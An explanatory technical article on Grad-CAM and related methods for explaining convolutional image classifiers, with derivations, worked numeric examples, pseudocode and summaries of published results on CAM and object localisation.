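# Grad-CAM: locating the image regions behind a network's class score with gradients

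## Background: feature maps, class scores and gradients

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a method for explaining the output of a convolutional neural network, for many years the standard type of network for recognising images. Given an image and one possible output, such as the class "dog", it produces a coarse heatmap of the image regions that support that output. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* for image classifiers, and also applied it to networks that write captions or answer questions about pictures. It combines feature maps and gradients, both of which such a network already supplies.

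### From image to class scores

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel and colour. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over this grid. Each filter is a block of numbers that the network acquired in training. At every position the layer multiplies the filter's numbers by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products, and a rectifier (ReLU) then replaces negative sums with zero. The grid that results from one filter is its feature map, or channel, and it holds large values where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. For a filter that moves one step at a time,

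$$A^k_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{h,w,u} \theta^k_{h,w,u}\, f_{i+h,\,j+w,\,u}\Big)$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation at row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, $f$ is the layer's input, and $\theta^k$ holds the filter's weights. The sum runs over the filter's height $h$, its width $w$ and all channels $u$ of the input. The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of feature maps, often after a pooling layer has shrunk them. Max-pooling, for instance, keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

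Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe a typical network of the period. It takes an image of 224×224 pixels, and its first layer, with 96 filters and a pooling step, produces 96 feature maps of 55×55 values. After four more convolutional layers, the network has 256 maps of 6×6 values. It joins these 6·6·256 = 9,216 values into one vector and passes it through two fully connected layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. The final layer computes one number for each class, the class score $y^c$, also called a logit.

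Class scores can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p^c = \frac{\exp(y^c)}{\sum_d \exp(y^d)}$$

Suppose a network with three classes gives scores of 5 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "car". The softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. If the score for "dog" falls to 1, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.96, although its own score has not changed. An optimiser can therefore raise a class's probability just by lowering the other scores. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised the score when they generated artificial images to represent a class. They also tried maximising the probability, but the images were less clear.

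### Where position survives

Each activation in a convolutional layer depends on a limited patch of the image, called its receptive field. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2016) describes this patch as the image locations that have a path through the network to the activation. Receptive fields grow from layer to layer but keep their spatial arrangement, so the top-left activation of a late feature map still corresponds to the top left of the image.

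The patches are also smaller in practice than the architecture allows. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured them in two networks, one trained on objects and one on scenes. They covered small pieces of many images and recorded where this changed a unit's activation. At the last pooling layer, where the maps are 6×6, a unit could in theory depend on a square 195 pixels wide. The measured width averaged about 70 pixels in both networks, but it varied considerably between units.

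Fully connected layers end this spatial correspondence. Each unit combines values from every position into a single number that has no coordinates. A dog's position can still affect that number, because the layer applies different weights to different positions. Engineers can recover some spatial information by rewriting fully connected layers as convolutions, which lets the classifier output a coarse spatial map.

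Early convolutional layers locate features more precisely than later ones, but those features are of little use for explaining a class. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore expect the last convolutional layers to offer the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail. In the network of Zeiler and Fergus, the second layer responds to corners and edges, the third to textures, the fourth to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports that in a VGG-16 network trained to classify scenes, the 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. No other layer matched as many object classes. The matches can be loose. One unit counts as an airplane detector even though its active area and the true airplane outlines overlap by only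 9.0% (shared area divided by combined area).

### The gradient of a class score

Large activations on the dog do not establish that the score for "dog" depends on them. What connects the two is the gradient of the class score with respect to an activation,

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

which states how fast $y^c$ changes when that one activation changes slightly and the others in its layer stay fixed. With a gradient of 0.3, an increase of 0.01 in the activation raises the score by about 0.003. A negative gradient means that the increase lowers the score.

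Backpropagation computes all these gradients in one backward pass. It applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer from the output to the input, so each layer reuses the result from the layer after it. Training uses the same procedure to work out how to adjust the network's weights. For a heatmap, the weights stay fixed and the pass starts from the score of the chosen class.

A toy network with two activations, $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, illustrates the steps. Two units compute $a - b = 1$ and $b - a = -1$, and the ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. The score is 3 times the first output plus 5 times the second, so it equals $3 \cdot 1 + 5 \cdot 0 = 3$.

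1. At the outputs of the two ReLUs the gradients equal the weights, 3 and 5.
2. The ReLU passes the 3 on, because its input was positive, and blocks the 5, because its input was negative.
3. Activation $a$ enters the surviving unit with weight +1 and $b$ with weight −1, so their gradients are 3 and −3.

Raising $a$ to 2.1 raises the score to 3.3, as the gradient predicts. For $a = 0$, the gradient predicts a fall to −3, but the second unit switches on and the score rises to 5. A gradient describes the effect of small changes around the given image, and it can predict badly what happens when something is removed entirely.

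Other layers have similar rules. A convolutional layer sends gradients back through flipped copies of its filters, and max-pooling sends each gradient to the position that held the maximum.

### What a heatmap should do

A heatmap of this sort shows which regions of an image support a given output. Selvaraju and colleagues say a good one should be class-discriminative and have high resolution. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, for example, the map for "cat" should mark the cat and not the dog, and it should be detailed enough to show the stripes that distinguish a tiger cat from other cats. They treat faithfulness separately, as a map's ability to accurately explain the function the network has learned.

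A map can have some of these properties and lack others. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, a crisp outline of the cow is high-resolution and may well be class-discriminative, but it is not faithful. A faithful map would mark the grass, and a viewer might think that was a mistake. Zeiler and Fergus found real cases in which the obvious guess about a network was wrong. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel. In another picture, the strongest map responded to people's faces, while the class probability depended on a dog.

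### Detailed maps at the pixels

By 2015 researchers had several ways to carry a class score back to the pixels. The most direct is the pixel-gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues, often called a saliency map. If the score were a linear function of the image, the weight of each pixel would measure its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image $I_0$ one can approximate it by a linear function,

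$$y^c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

where $w$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. The map shows the absolute value of this gradient at each pixel, or the largest of the three absolute values in a colour image. One backward pass suffices, and the network needs no training beyond ordinary class labels. Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to find objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, with an extra step that spread the marked pixels over areas of similar colour. They missed the object in 46.4% of test images, counting five guesses per image, against 29.9% for the winner, whose method had more than class labels to learn from. Taking absolute values has a price, though. A pixel whose brightening would lower the score appears just as bright as one that would raise it, so the map shows influence and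 not strictly support.

Deconvolution, the method of Zeiler and Fergus, aims to show which pattern in the image caused a given activation. It keeps that activation, sets all others in the layer to zero, and runs the network's operations in reverse. It undoes the pooling with the recorded positions of the maxima, removes negative values with a ReLU, and applies flipped filters to reach the layer below. Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that this computation differs from a gradient only at the ReLU. Backpropagation blocks a value where the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass, while deconvolution ignores that input and blocks negative values arriving from above. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) applied both conditions and named the result guided backpropagation. The table shows what each method passes down when a 3 or a −3 arrives at a ReLU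 from above.

| Input to the ReLU in the forward pass | Value from above | Pixel gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| positive | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| negative | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| negative | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation yields the cleanest pictures of the three, with sharp eyes, ears and fur. But in an example from Selvaraju and colleagues, its maps for "cat" and "dog" on the same photograph are very similar. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) also lists deconvolution and guided backpropagation as relatively high-resolution but not class-discriminative.

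This criticism does not seem to hold for pixel-gradient maps, although Selvaraju and colleagues extend it to them. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) computed all three kinds of map for a picture of a tabby cat in VGG-16, first for the highest-scoring class and then for other classes picked at random. The pixel-gradient map changed greatly with the class, while the other two hardly changed. Pixel-gradient maps are noisy, however, which makes it hard for a viewer to tell what they mark.

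Nie and colleagues also explain why this happens by analysing a small network with random weights. In this network, a map is, for each patch of the image, a weighted sum of the filters that responded to the patch, and the weights connect those filters to the chosen class. In the pixel gradient, positive and negative weights occur equally often, so the sum comes out as noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights, which leaves something close to a plain average of filters that all resemble the patch a little, and this average resembles the patch itself. Which filters drop out depends on the class, but with enough filters any selection gives nearly the same average. For filters of 3×3 pixels and three colours, on the order of a thousand is enough. Guided backpropagation therefore partly redraws the input image whichever class is chosen, and deconvolution does much the same once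 the network contains max-pooling. The theorem covers only random weights. For trained networks, the explanation relies more on experiments like the one with the tabby, which agree with it.

### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus used a method that doesn't need gradients. They covered part of an image with a grey square, ran the network again, recorded the probability of the correct class, and repeated this with the square in other places. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball in the picture stayed visible, the network's prediction became "tennis ball". The method gives different maps for different classes because it records the output for a chosen class. It also measures an actual change in the output, whereas a gradient only extrapolates from a very small change.

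The result depends on the size of the square. Selvaraju and colleagues tried widths from 10 to 90 pixels and settled on 35 as a reasonable balance between sharpness and smoothness. The larger problem is the amount of computation, since every position of the square requires a full run of the network. Zhou and colleagues needed about 5,000 altered copies of each image to measure receptive fields with 11×11-pixel patches moved three pixels at a time. A gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass. In 2015, class activation mapping (CAM) produced class-discriminative maps from the last feature maps without the repeated runs, but only in networks with a particular kind of final layer.

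## CAM: a class map that depends on the architecture

Class activation mapping works on networks whose final layers are simple enough for a class score to split exactly into contributions from each position. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) apply global average pooling to the feature maps from the last convolutional layer, which replaces each map with its mean. A single linear layer turns these means into class scores, which go to the softmax.

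### Where global average pooling came from

The pooling step is older than CAM. *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) proposed it to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits its training images too closely and does worse on new ones. Fully connected layers are prone to overfitting because they have so many weights, while averaging has none to train. In VGG-11, a fairly simple network, one fully connected layer needs a matrix of 25,088×4,096 weights, which takes up almost 400 MB according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

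Lin and colleagues gave their last layer one feature map per class and passed each map's mean directly to the softmax, so each map already showed which parts of the image counted as evidence for its class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, this network misclassified 10.41% of the test images. With a fully connected layer in place of the averaging, the error was 11.59%, or 10.88% with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

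Zhou and colleagues dropped the rule of one map per class. Their networks have 1,024 feature maps before the pooling step, and the linear layer learns a weight for each map in each class. A feature map that responds to fur can then support many animal classes. But no single feature map shows the evidence for a class any more, so CAM has to build a class map by combining them.

### Swapping the two sums

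Let $w_k^c$ be the weight that connects feature map $k$ to class $c$, and let $Z$ be the number of positions in a feature map. The class score is

$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right)$$

The inner sum is the pooling and the outer sum is the linear layer. Since $w_k^c$ is the same at every position, the two sums can change places:

$$y^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \left( \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij} \right) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

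The grid $M^c$ is the class activation map, and its values average to the class score. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum, without the factor $1/Z$, so their values add up to the score. They also set the bias, a constant that a linear layer normally adds to each score, to zero because it made little or no difference to classification. If a bias $b^c$ is included, the map averages to $y^c - b^c$.

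Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, interpret the second formula as an equivalent network that first classifies each position separately, using only the image patch in that position's receptive field, and then averages the results. Each value $M^c_{ij}$ is therefore the score of one patch for class $c$. Training, however, compares only the average with the image's label. If an image is labelled "dog", the network can distribute the evidence for "dog" over the patches in any way that gives a good average.

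### A worked example

Take a network with two feature maps of 2×2 values and two classes:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The final layer has weights 2 and −1 for "cat", and −1 and 2 for "dog".

1. Pooling gives (4 + 0 + 0 + 2)/4 = 1.5 for the first map and (0 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4 = 1 for the second.
2. The class scores are 2·1.5 − 1·1 = 2 for "cat" and −1·1.5 + 2·1 = 0.5 for "dog". The softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.18.
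3. The same weights, applied to the feature maps before pooling, give the two class maps:

$$M^{\text{cat}} = 2A^1 - A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & -2 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{\text{dog}} = -A^1 + 2A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & 4 \\ 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The cat map's values add up to 8 and average 2, which is the cat score. The dog map's values add up to 2 and average 0.5, which is the dog score. The top-left position contributes 8/4 = 2 to the cat score, the bottom-right adds 1, and the other two subtract 0.5 each. The top-left position also lowers the dog score by 1. Because each class has its own weights, CAM is class-discriminative whenever two classes' weights differ enough. For a real image, the last step is to enlarge the coarse map to the size of the image. In one photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" marked the round upper part and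 the map for "palace" marked the flat part below.

The map splits up the class score and not the probability, and the two can come apart. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, point out that adding the same number to one feature map's weights for all classes leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose the second feature map's weights rise by 3, from −1 to 2 for "cat" and from 2 to 5 for "dog". The scores become 5 and 3.5. Their difference is still 1.5, so the probabilities are still 0.82 and 0.18. But the cat map is now

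$$2A^1 + 2A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

and two positions that counted against "cat" now count for it. Two networks can therefore agree on the probabilities of every image and still have different class maps.

To remove this ambiguity, Oh and Noh trained a second output layer that makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, and used that layer's weights for the map. The share of ImageNet images for which both the class and the object's box were right rose from 47.69% to 49.44% with ResNet-50, but only from 43.13% to 43.14% with VGG-16. They also dimmed each image outside the marked region and measured how far the network's confidence fell, where a smaller fall is better. The average fall shrank from 44.17% to 13.86% for bird species on ResNet-50, but grew from 31.45% to 43.58% for car models on VGG-16. Their maps also leave out negative weights, so the second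 layer may not be the only cause of the large improvement on birds.

### Rebuilding the network

The two sums can change places only because everything after the feature maps is linear. AlexNet and VGGnet, two standard classifiers of the time, have several fully connected layers there, with ReLUs in between. Applying a ReLU before or after summing can give different results. If two positions contribute 3 and −2, applying the ReLU to their sum gives 1, while applying it to each contribution and then summing gives 3. After such a layer, the score can't be divided exactly among positions using one weight per feature map.

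Zhou and colleagues therefore rebuilt the networks. They removed the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGGnet, along with the last pooling layer before them. GoogLeNet already averaged its final feature maps, but these measured only 7×7, so the researchers removed its last few convolutional layers to use earlier, higher-resolution maps. The feature maps then measured 13×13 in AlexNet and 14×14 in the other two. They added a convolutional layer with 1,024 3×3 filters to each network, followed by global average pooling and a linear layer with a softmax. Finally, they fine-tuned the networks on the 1.3 million images and 1,000 classes of the ImageNet challenge.

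The table shows the loss in classification accuracy on the challenge's validation images, measured by top-1 and top-5 error. Top-1 error is the percentage of images for which the highest-scoring class is wrong, and top-5 error is the percentage for which the correct class is not among the five highest-scoring classes.

| Network | Top-1 error, original | Top-1 error, rebuilt | Top-5 error, original | Top-5 error, rebuilt |
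|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGnet | 31.2 | 33.4 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9 | 35.0 | 11.3 | 13.2 |
| AlexNet | 42.6 | 51.1 | 19.5 | 26.3 |
| AlexNet with two more convolutional layers | 42.6 | 44.9 | 19.5 | 20.9 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the usual loss of accuracy as 1–2%. That fits the top-5 figures better than the top-1 figures, where VGGnet loses 2.2 points and GoogLeNet 3.1. AlexNet loses 8.5 points, though adding two convolutional layers recovered most of them. In the conference version of the paper, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) report that the change also cuts VGGnet's parameters by about 90%.

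Someone who wants to explain an existing classifier may care less about the lost accuracy than about the map coming from a different network. The rebuilt VGGnet has new final layers and retrained weights, and it makes different mistakes, so its map may do little to explain why the original misclassified an image. Networks such as ResNet-50 avoid this problem because they already end in global average pooling and one linear layer.

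CAM can also be applied to a new task without retraining the convolutional layers. Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the pooled values of the rebuilt GoogLeNet and used the classifier's weights for the map. This method produced maps for human activities and, with 350 street photographs that contained text, a detector that marked lettering.

### Finding objects without box labels

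Zhou and colleagues tested the maps by using them to draw boxes around objects. They kept the positions with values above 20% of the map's maximum, found the largest connected region among them, and drew the smallest box around it. In the cat map above, the threshold would be 1.6, so the positions with 8 and 4 would remain. They drew a box this way for each of the five highest-scoring classes. An answer counts as correct only if both the class and the box are right, so the localization error includes classification mistakes.

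On the validation images, CAM had a top-5 localisation error of 43.0% with the rebuilt GoogLeNet and 45.1% with the rebuilt VGGnet. Boxes from pixel-gradient maps on the original versions of these networks gave 50.6% and 51.5%. For AlexNet, CAM was only slightly better, at 52.2% against 52.6%, although the rebuilt AlexNet also had a much higher classification error. The size of the feature maps seems to matter too. CAM on the original GoogLeNet, which has 7×7 maps, had an error of 49.3%, even though that network classified images better than the rebuilt one.

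The best-known result comes from the test images of the 2014 challenge, where the rebuilt GoogLeNet, trained without boxes, had a top-5 error of 37.1%, against 34.2% for an AlexNet trained with boxes. Zhou and colleagues got 37.1% by dividing the five guesses among three classes, with a tight and a loose box for each of the two highest-scoring classes and one loose box for the third. They adopted this rule because it helped on the validation images, which do have boxes. With one box per class, the error was 42.9%, still below the 46.4% of Simonyan and colleagues' pixel-gradient method. The comparison with AlexNet also favors CAM because GoogLeNet is the stronger network, with an error of 26.7% when trained with boxes.

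A second experiment used photographs of 200 bird species. CAM's boxes overlapped the true boxes by at least 50% in 41.0% of images, compared with 5.5% by chance. Cropping the photographs to CAM's boxes raised species recognition accuracy from 63.0% to 67.8%, and cropping to the true boxes raised it to 70.5%. So the regions CAM marked held much of what a classifier needs to tell the species apart, even where the box fit the bird poorly.

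The 20% threshold is a weak point. Choe and colleagues argue that the best threshold depends on the data and the network, and that a fixed value can put some methods at a disadvantage. They compared CAM with five later methods built on it, tuned each on the same small set of images with boxes, and scored each at its best threshold. Averaged over three networks, CAM located the object in 62.4% of ImageNet images, and the later methods scored between 1.2 points lower and 0.2 points higher. But a fixed blob in the centre of every image scored 48.9%, so a good part of any such score comes from photographers' habit of putting the object in the middle.

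### Average or maximum

Oquab, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Is object localization for free?*, used global max pooling, which reduces a feature map to its highest value instead of its mean. In training, the error then flows back only to the highest-scoring window of the image. Their network learned to predict roughly where an object was but not how far it extended.

Zhou and colleagues argue that average pooling encourages the network to find the whole object, because every additional part it detects raises the mean. In the feature map $A^1$ above, raising the 2 to a 3 lifts the mean from 1.5 to 1.75, while the maximum stays at 4. With max pooling, the network gains nothing from detecting other parts once it has found the most discriminative one. Max pooling also breaks the derivation, since the values of the class map no longer average to the score.

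To test the argument, they trained the rebuilt GoogLeNet with each kind of pooling. The top-1 classification error was nearly the same, at 35.0% with average pooling and 35.6% with max pooling. The top-5 localisation error was 43.0% with average pooling and 45.3% with max pooling. Average pooling localised better, as predicted, but the difference is small, and some of it may come from slightly better classification.

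### Why the maps often cover only part of an object

Even with average pooling, CAM tends to mark the most distinctive part of an object, such as the head of a bird. *CAM Back Again* (Yasuki and Taki, 2024) traces this to two causes. The first is the pooling itself. A feature that is active at only one position of a 14×14 map has a mean of 1/196 of its peak value, so it needs a large weight to affect the score. The class map multiplies this weight by the full peak value, which makes the small region the brightest part of the map. The second cause is negative weights. A feature map with a negative weight lowers the class map wherever it is active on the object, as $A^2$ does at two positions of the cat map.

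Newer convolutional networks have this problem less. On the bird photographs, Yasuki and Taki scored boxes at the best threshold and averaged the results over a lenient, a medium and a strict requirement for overlap. Plain CAM scored 63% with a ResNet and 76.7% with RepLKNet, a network with very large filters whose feature maps tend to cover the whole bird. When they discarded the class weights and used the main pattern shared by RepLKNet's feature maps (the first principal component), the score rose to 80.4%, although such a map is not tied to any class and does not explain the network's decision.

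A good box is therefore weak evidence of a faithful map, and Choe and colleagues describe a case in which accurate boxes and faithful maps conflict. Photographs of ducks usually contain more water than duck feet, so a patch of water can be better evidence for "duck" than a patch with feet. A classifier that has learned this will produce a map that gives the water higher scores than the feet, so no threshold can separate the duck from its background. A better method of drawing the map would not weaken the association, but adding training images of water without ducks would.

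### Other sources for the weights

CAM needs a final layer of a particular form because it takes its weights directly from that layer. The weighted sum of feature maps doesn't itself require that form. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* and found the same sum in most later methods, which differ partly in how they estimate the weights. Grad-CAM computes the weights from gradients. On a network built for CAM, it produces the same map as CAM, apart from a constant factor and the removal of negative values.

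## How Grad-CAM computes its map

Selvaraju and colleagues released Grad-CAM as a preprint in October 2016, presented it at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2017, and published a longer version in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2019. Grad-CAM computes a weighted sum of feature maps and gets the weights from gradients, so it works on a trained network without any changes.

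### The steps

A user picks an image, a class $c$ and a convolutional layer, usually the last one. The program then does the following:

1. It runs the image through the network and stores the class scores and the layer's feature maps $A^k$, as they stand after the ReLU.
2. It builds the one-hot seed, a vector with a 1 for class $c$ and a 0 for every other class.
3. It starts a backward pass from this seed at the class scores and stops at the chosen layer. This gives the gradient $\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ for every position of every feature map.
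4. It averages the gradients over each feature map. The average is that map's channel weight, $\alpha_k^c$.
5. It multiplies each feature map by its channel weight and adds up the results.
6. It replaces negative sums with zero, which leaves the coarse map $L^c$.
7. It scales the coarse map to values between 0 and 1 and enlarges it to the size of the image.

Two formulas cover steps 3 to 6:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

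As before, $Z$ is the number of positions in a feature map. In pseudocode, the whole method is:

```
A, y = forward(network, image, layer)     # feature maps, class scores
seed = zeros(length(y))
seed[c] = 1
G = backward(seed, from = y, to = A)      # one gradient per activation

L = 0
for each feature map k:
    alpha = mean(G[k])                    # channel weight
    L = L + alpha * A[k]

L = relu(L)
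if max(L) > 0:
    L = L / max(L)
return enlarge(L, size(image))
```

The backward pass is short because it stops at the target convolutional layer rather than continuing to the pixels. In VGG-16, with the last convolutional layer as the target, it crosses three fully connected layers and one pooling layer. To map another class in the same image, Grad-CAM can reuse the forward pass and run only a new backward pass from that class's score.

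### What a channel weight measures

If every value in feature map $k$ rises by a small amount $\varepsilon$, each position changes the class score by about its gradient times $\varepsilon$, and these changes add up to about $Z\,\alpha_k^c\,\varepsilon$. The channel weight $\alpha_k^c$ therefore measures how the score responds when a feature becomes slightly stronger across the whole image.

In the journal version, Selvaraju and colleagues describe each Grad-CAM weight as a "partial linearization" of the network after the chosen layer. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps exactly as the network computed them, but replaces the later layers with a slope computed from gradients. Unless those layers are linear, the slope holds only near the given image.

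In the same paper, Selvaraju and colleagues checked whether these weights make sense by labelling the channels of a VGG-16 network trained to recognise scenes. They used an existing method that matches each channel to the kind of object or material where it is most active. For a picture that the network classified as a bookstore, the channels with the highest weights included detectors for books and shelves, while those with the lowest weights included detectors for sky, road, water and cars.

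The list is plausible, though it comes from a handful of selected pictures. It also shows how a channel's weight differs from its effect on the map. A photograph taken inside a bookstore contains no sky, so the sky channel should be almost zero everywhere, and its strongly negative weight barely changes the map. If a window showed some sky, the weight would make the map darker there.

### What the one-hot seed does

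Selvaraju and colleagues write that at the start of the backward pass, "gradients are set to zero for all classes except the desired class", which gets a 1. These values are the ordinary derivatives of the desired class's score with respect to each class score, and the zeros don't remove the other classes from the network.

Backpropagation starts with the derivative of the class score $y^c$ with respect to each of the network's outputs, which are the class scores. The derivative of $y^c$ with respect to itself is 1. Its derivative with respect to any other score is 0, because no class score is an input to another. These derivatives form the one-hot vector that seeds backpropagation.

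A matrix makes it clear what happens next. Put all the activations of the chosen layer into one long vector $a$, and let $J$ be the matrix that has one row for each class and one column for each activation:

$$J_{dm} = \frac{\partial y^d}{\partial a_m}$$

A backward pass with seed $s$ computes the product

$$s^\top J = \sum_d s_d\,\frac{\partial y^d}{\partial a}$$

If the seed $s$ has a 1 for class $c$ and zeros elsewhere, only the term for $c$ remains in the sum. The result is row $c$ of the matrix, which is the gradient of $y^c$. Using 2 instead of 1 would double all the gradients, but the scaling in step 7 would remove the difference.

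The program never has to build the whole matrix. For VGG-16 with 1,000 classes, $J$ would have 1,000 rows and 14·14·512 = 100,352 columns, or about 100 million entries. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the actual computation as a series of matrix products. For VGG-16 it can be written as

$$s^\top J = s^\top\, W_3\, D_2\, W_2\, D_1\, W_1\, P$$

where $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ are the weights of the three fully connected layers. $D_1$ and $D_2$ stand for the ReLUs between them and contain a 1 for each unit that was active in the forward pass and a 0 for each unit that was not. $P$ stands for the max-pooling layer. Backpropagation works through the product from left to right, so it only ever has to store one vector.

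The first product, $s^\top W_3$, selects the row of the last layer's weights that holds the 4,096 weights leading to class $c$. The remaining factors depend on the image and the network but are the same for every class, so the choice of class affects the calculation only through that row.

The seed leaves the network's weights, activations and class scores unchanged, including the scores of classes with a zero in the seed. It also doesn't remove features that several classes share. If a channel for fur raises the scores of both "cat" and "dog", it has a positive channel weight for both, and the map for "cat" may mark some of the dog's fur. Two classes with similar weights in the last layer, such as two breeds of dog, tend to have similar maps.

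The zeros have this effect only if the backward pass starts at the class scores. Software doesn't always start there by default. MathWorks' *gradCAM* function for MATLAB starts from the network's final layer unless the user names another one. If that layer is a softmax, the function differentiates a probability, which depends on all the scores.

### A fully connected example

The CAM example used two feature maps:

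$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now suppose that the network does not average them. It lines up their eight values row by row, first those of $A^1$ and then those of $A^2$, and passes them to a single fully connected layer with a row of weights for "cat" and a row for "dog":

$$a = (4,\,0,\,0,\,2,\;\;0,\,2,\,2,\,0)$$

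$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 2 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The score for "cat" is 2·4 − 1·2 = 6, and the score for "dog" is −1·4 + 2·2 = 0. CAM doesn't work on this network because a feature map no longer has a single weight for each class. The first feature map, for example, has four weights for "cat", which differ by position.

Grad-CAM can. Since the layer is linear, the matrix of derivatives $J$ is simply $W$. For "cat", the seed is (1, 0), and multiplying it by $W$ gives the first row. Arranged as two grids again, the gradients are

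$$\frac{\partial y^{\text{cat}}}{\partial A^1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial y^{\text{cat}}}{\partial A^2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Their averages are the channel weights, 2/4 = 0.5 and −1/4 = −0.25. The weighted sum and the ReLU then give

$$0.5A^1 - 0.25A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; L^{\text{cat}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

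The map highlights the top-left and bottom-right positions, where the first feature map is active. The bottom-right position appears even though the network has no weights in the bottom row, because Grad-CAM applies each channel's weight equally to every position.

For "dog", the seed (0, 1) picks the second row of $W$. The channel weights are −0.25 and 0.5, and the map is

$$-0.25A^1 + 0.5A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; L^{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

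The two maps have no position in common. Both come from the same forward pass, with the same activations and scores of 6 and 0.

A seed of (1, 1) shows what the zeros are for. It adds the two rows of $W$, which amounts to differentiating the sum of the two scores. Both channel weights are now (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25, and the map becomes

$$0.25A^1 + 0.25A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

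All four positions have positive values. The brightest belongs to "cat", but the other three are equal, even though one belongs to "cat" and two to "dog". Such a map does not separate the cat from the dog, and shows only roughly where the network found features of any kind.

### Why the negative values go

Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU to keep only the features with a positive influence on the chosen class. They expect positions with negative values to belong to other classes in the image. The example is consistent with this, since the dog map marks the two positions where the sum for "cat" is −0.5.

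Grad-CAM applies the ReLU after summing the weighted channels, so channels with negative weights still affect the map. Suppose a channel with weight 0.5 and a channel with weight −0.25 both have an activation of 4 at the same position. The sum there is 2 − 1 = 1. Without the negative channel, it would be 2. If the negative channel had an activation of 10 instead, the sum would be −0.5, which the ReLU would change to 0, and the position would be black.

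As a result, a dark area in a Grad-CAM map can mean either that the network found nothing relevant there or that it found strong evidence against the class.

The evidence against a class is easy to recover, however. If the program reverses the sign of all the gradients and leaves the other steps alone, the map shows the positions that the ReLU would otherwise have removed. Selvaraju and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation, because taking away what is in those regions should make the network more confident in the class. In the example, the reversed map for "cat" is

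$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and deleting the second feature map's activation at the top right does raise the cat score, from 6 to 8.

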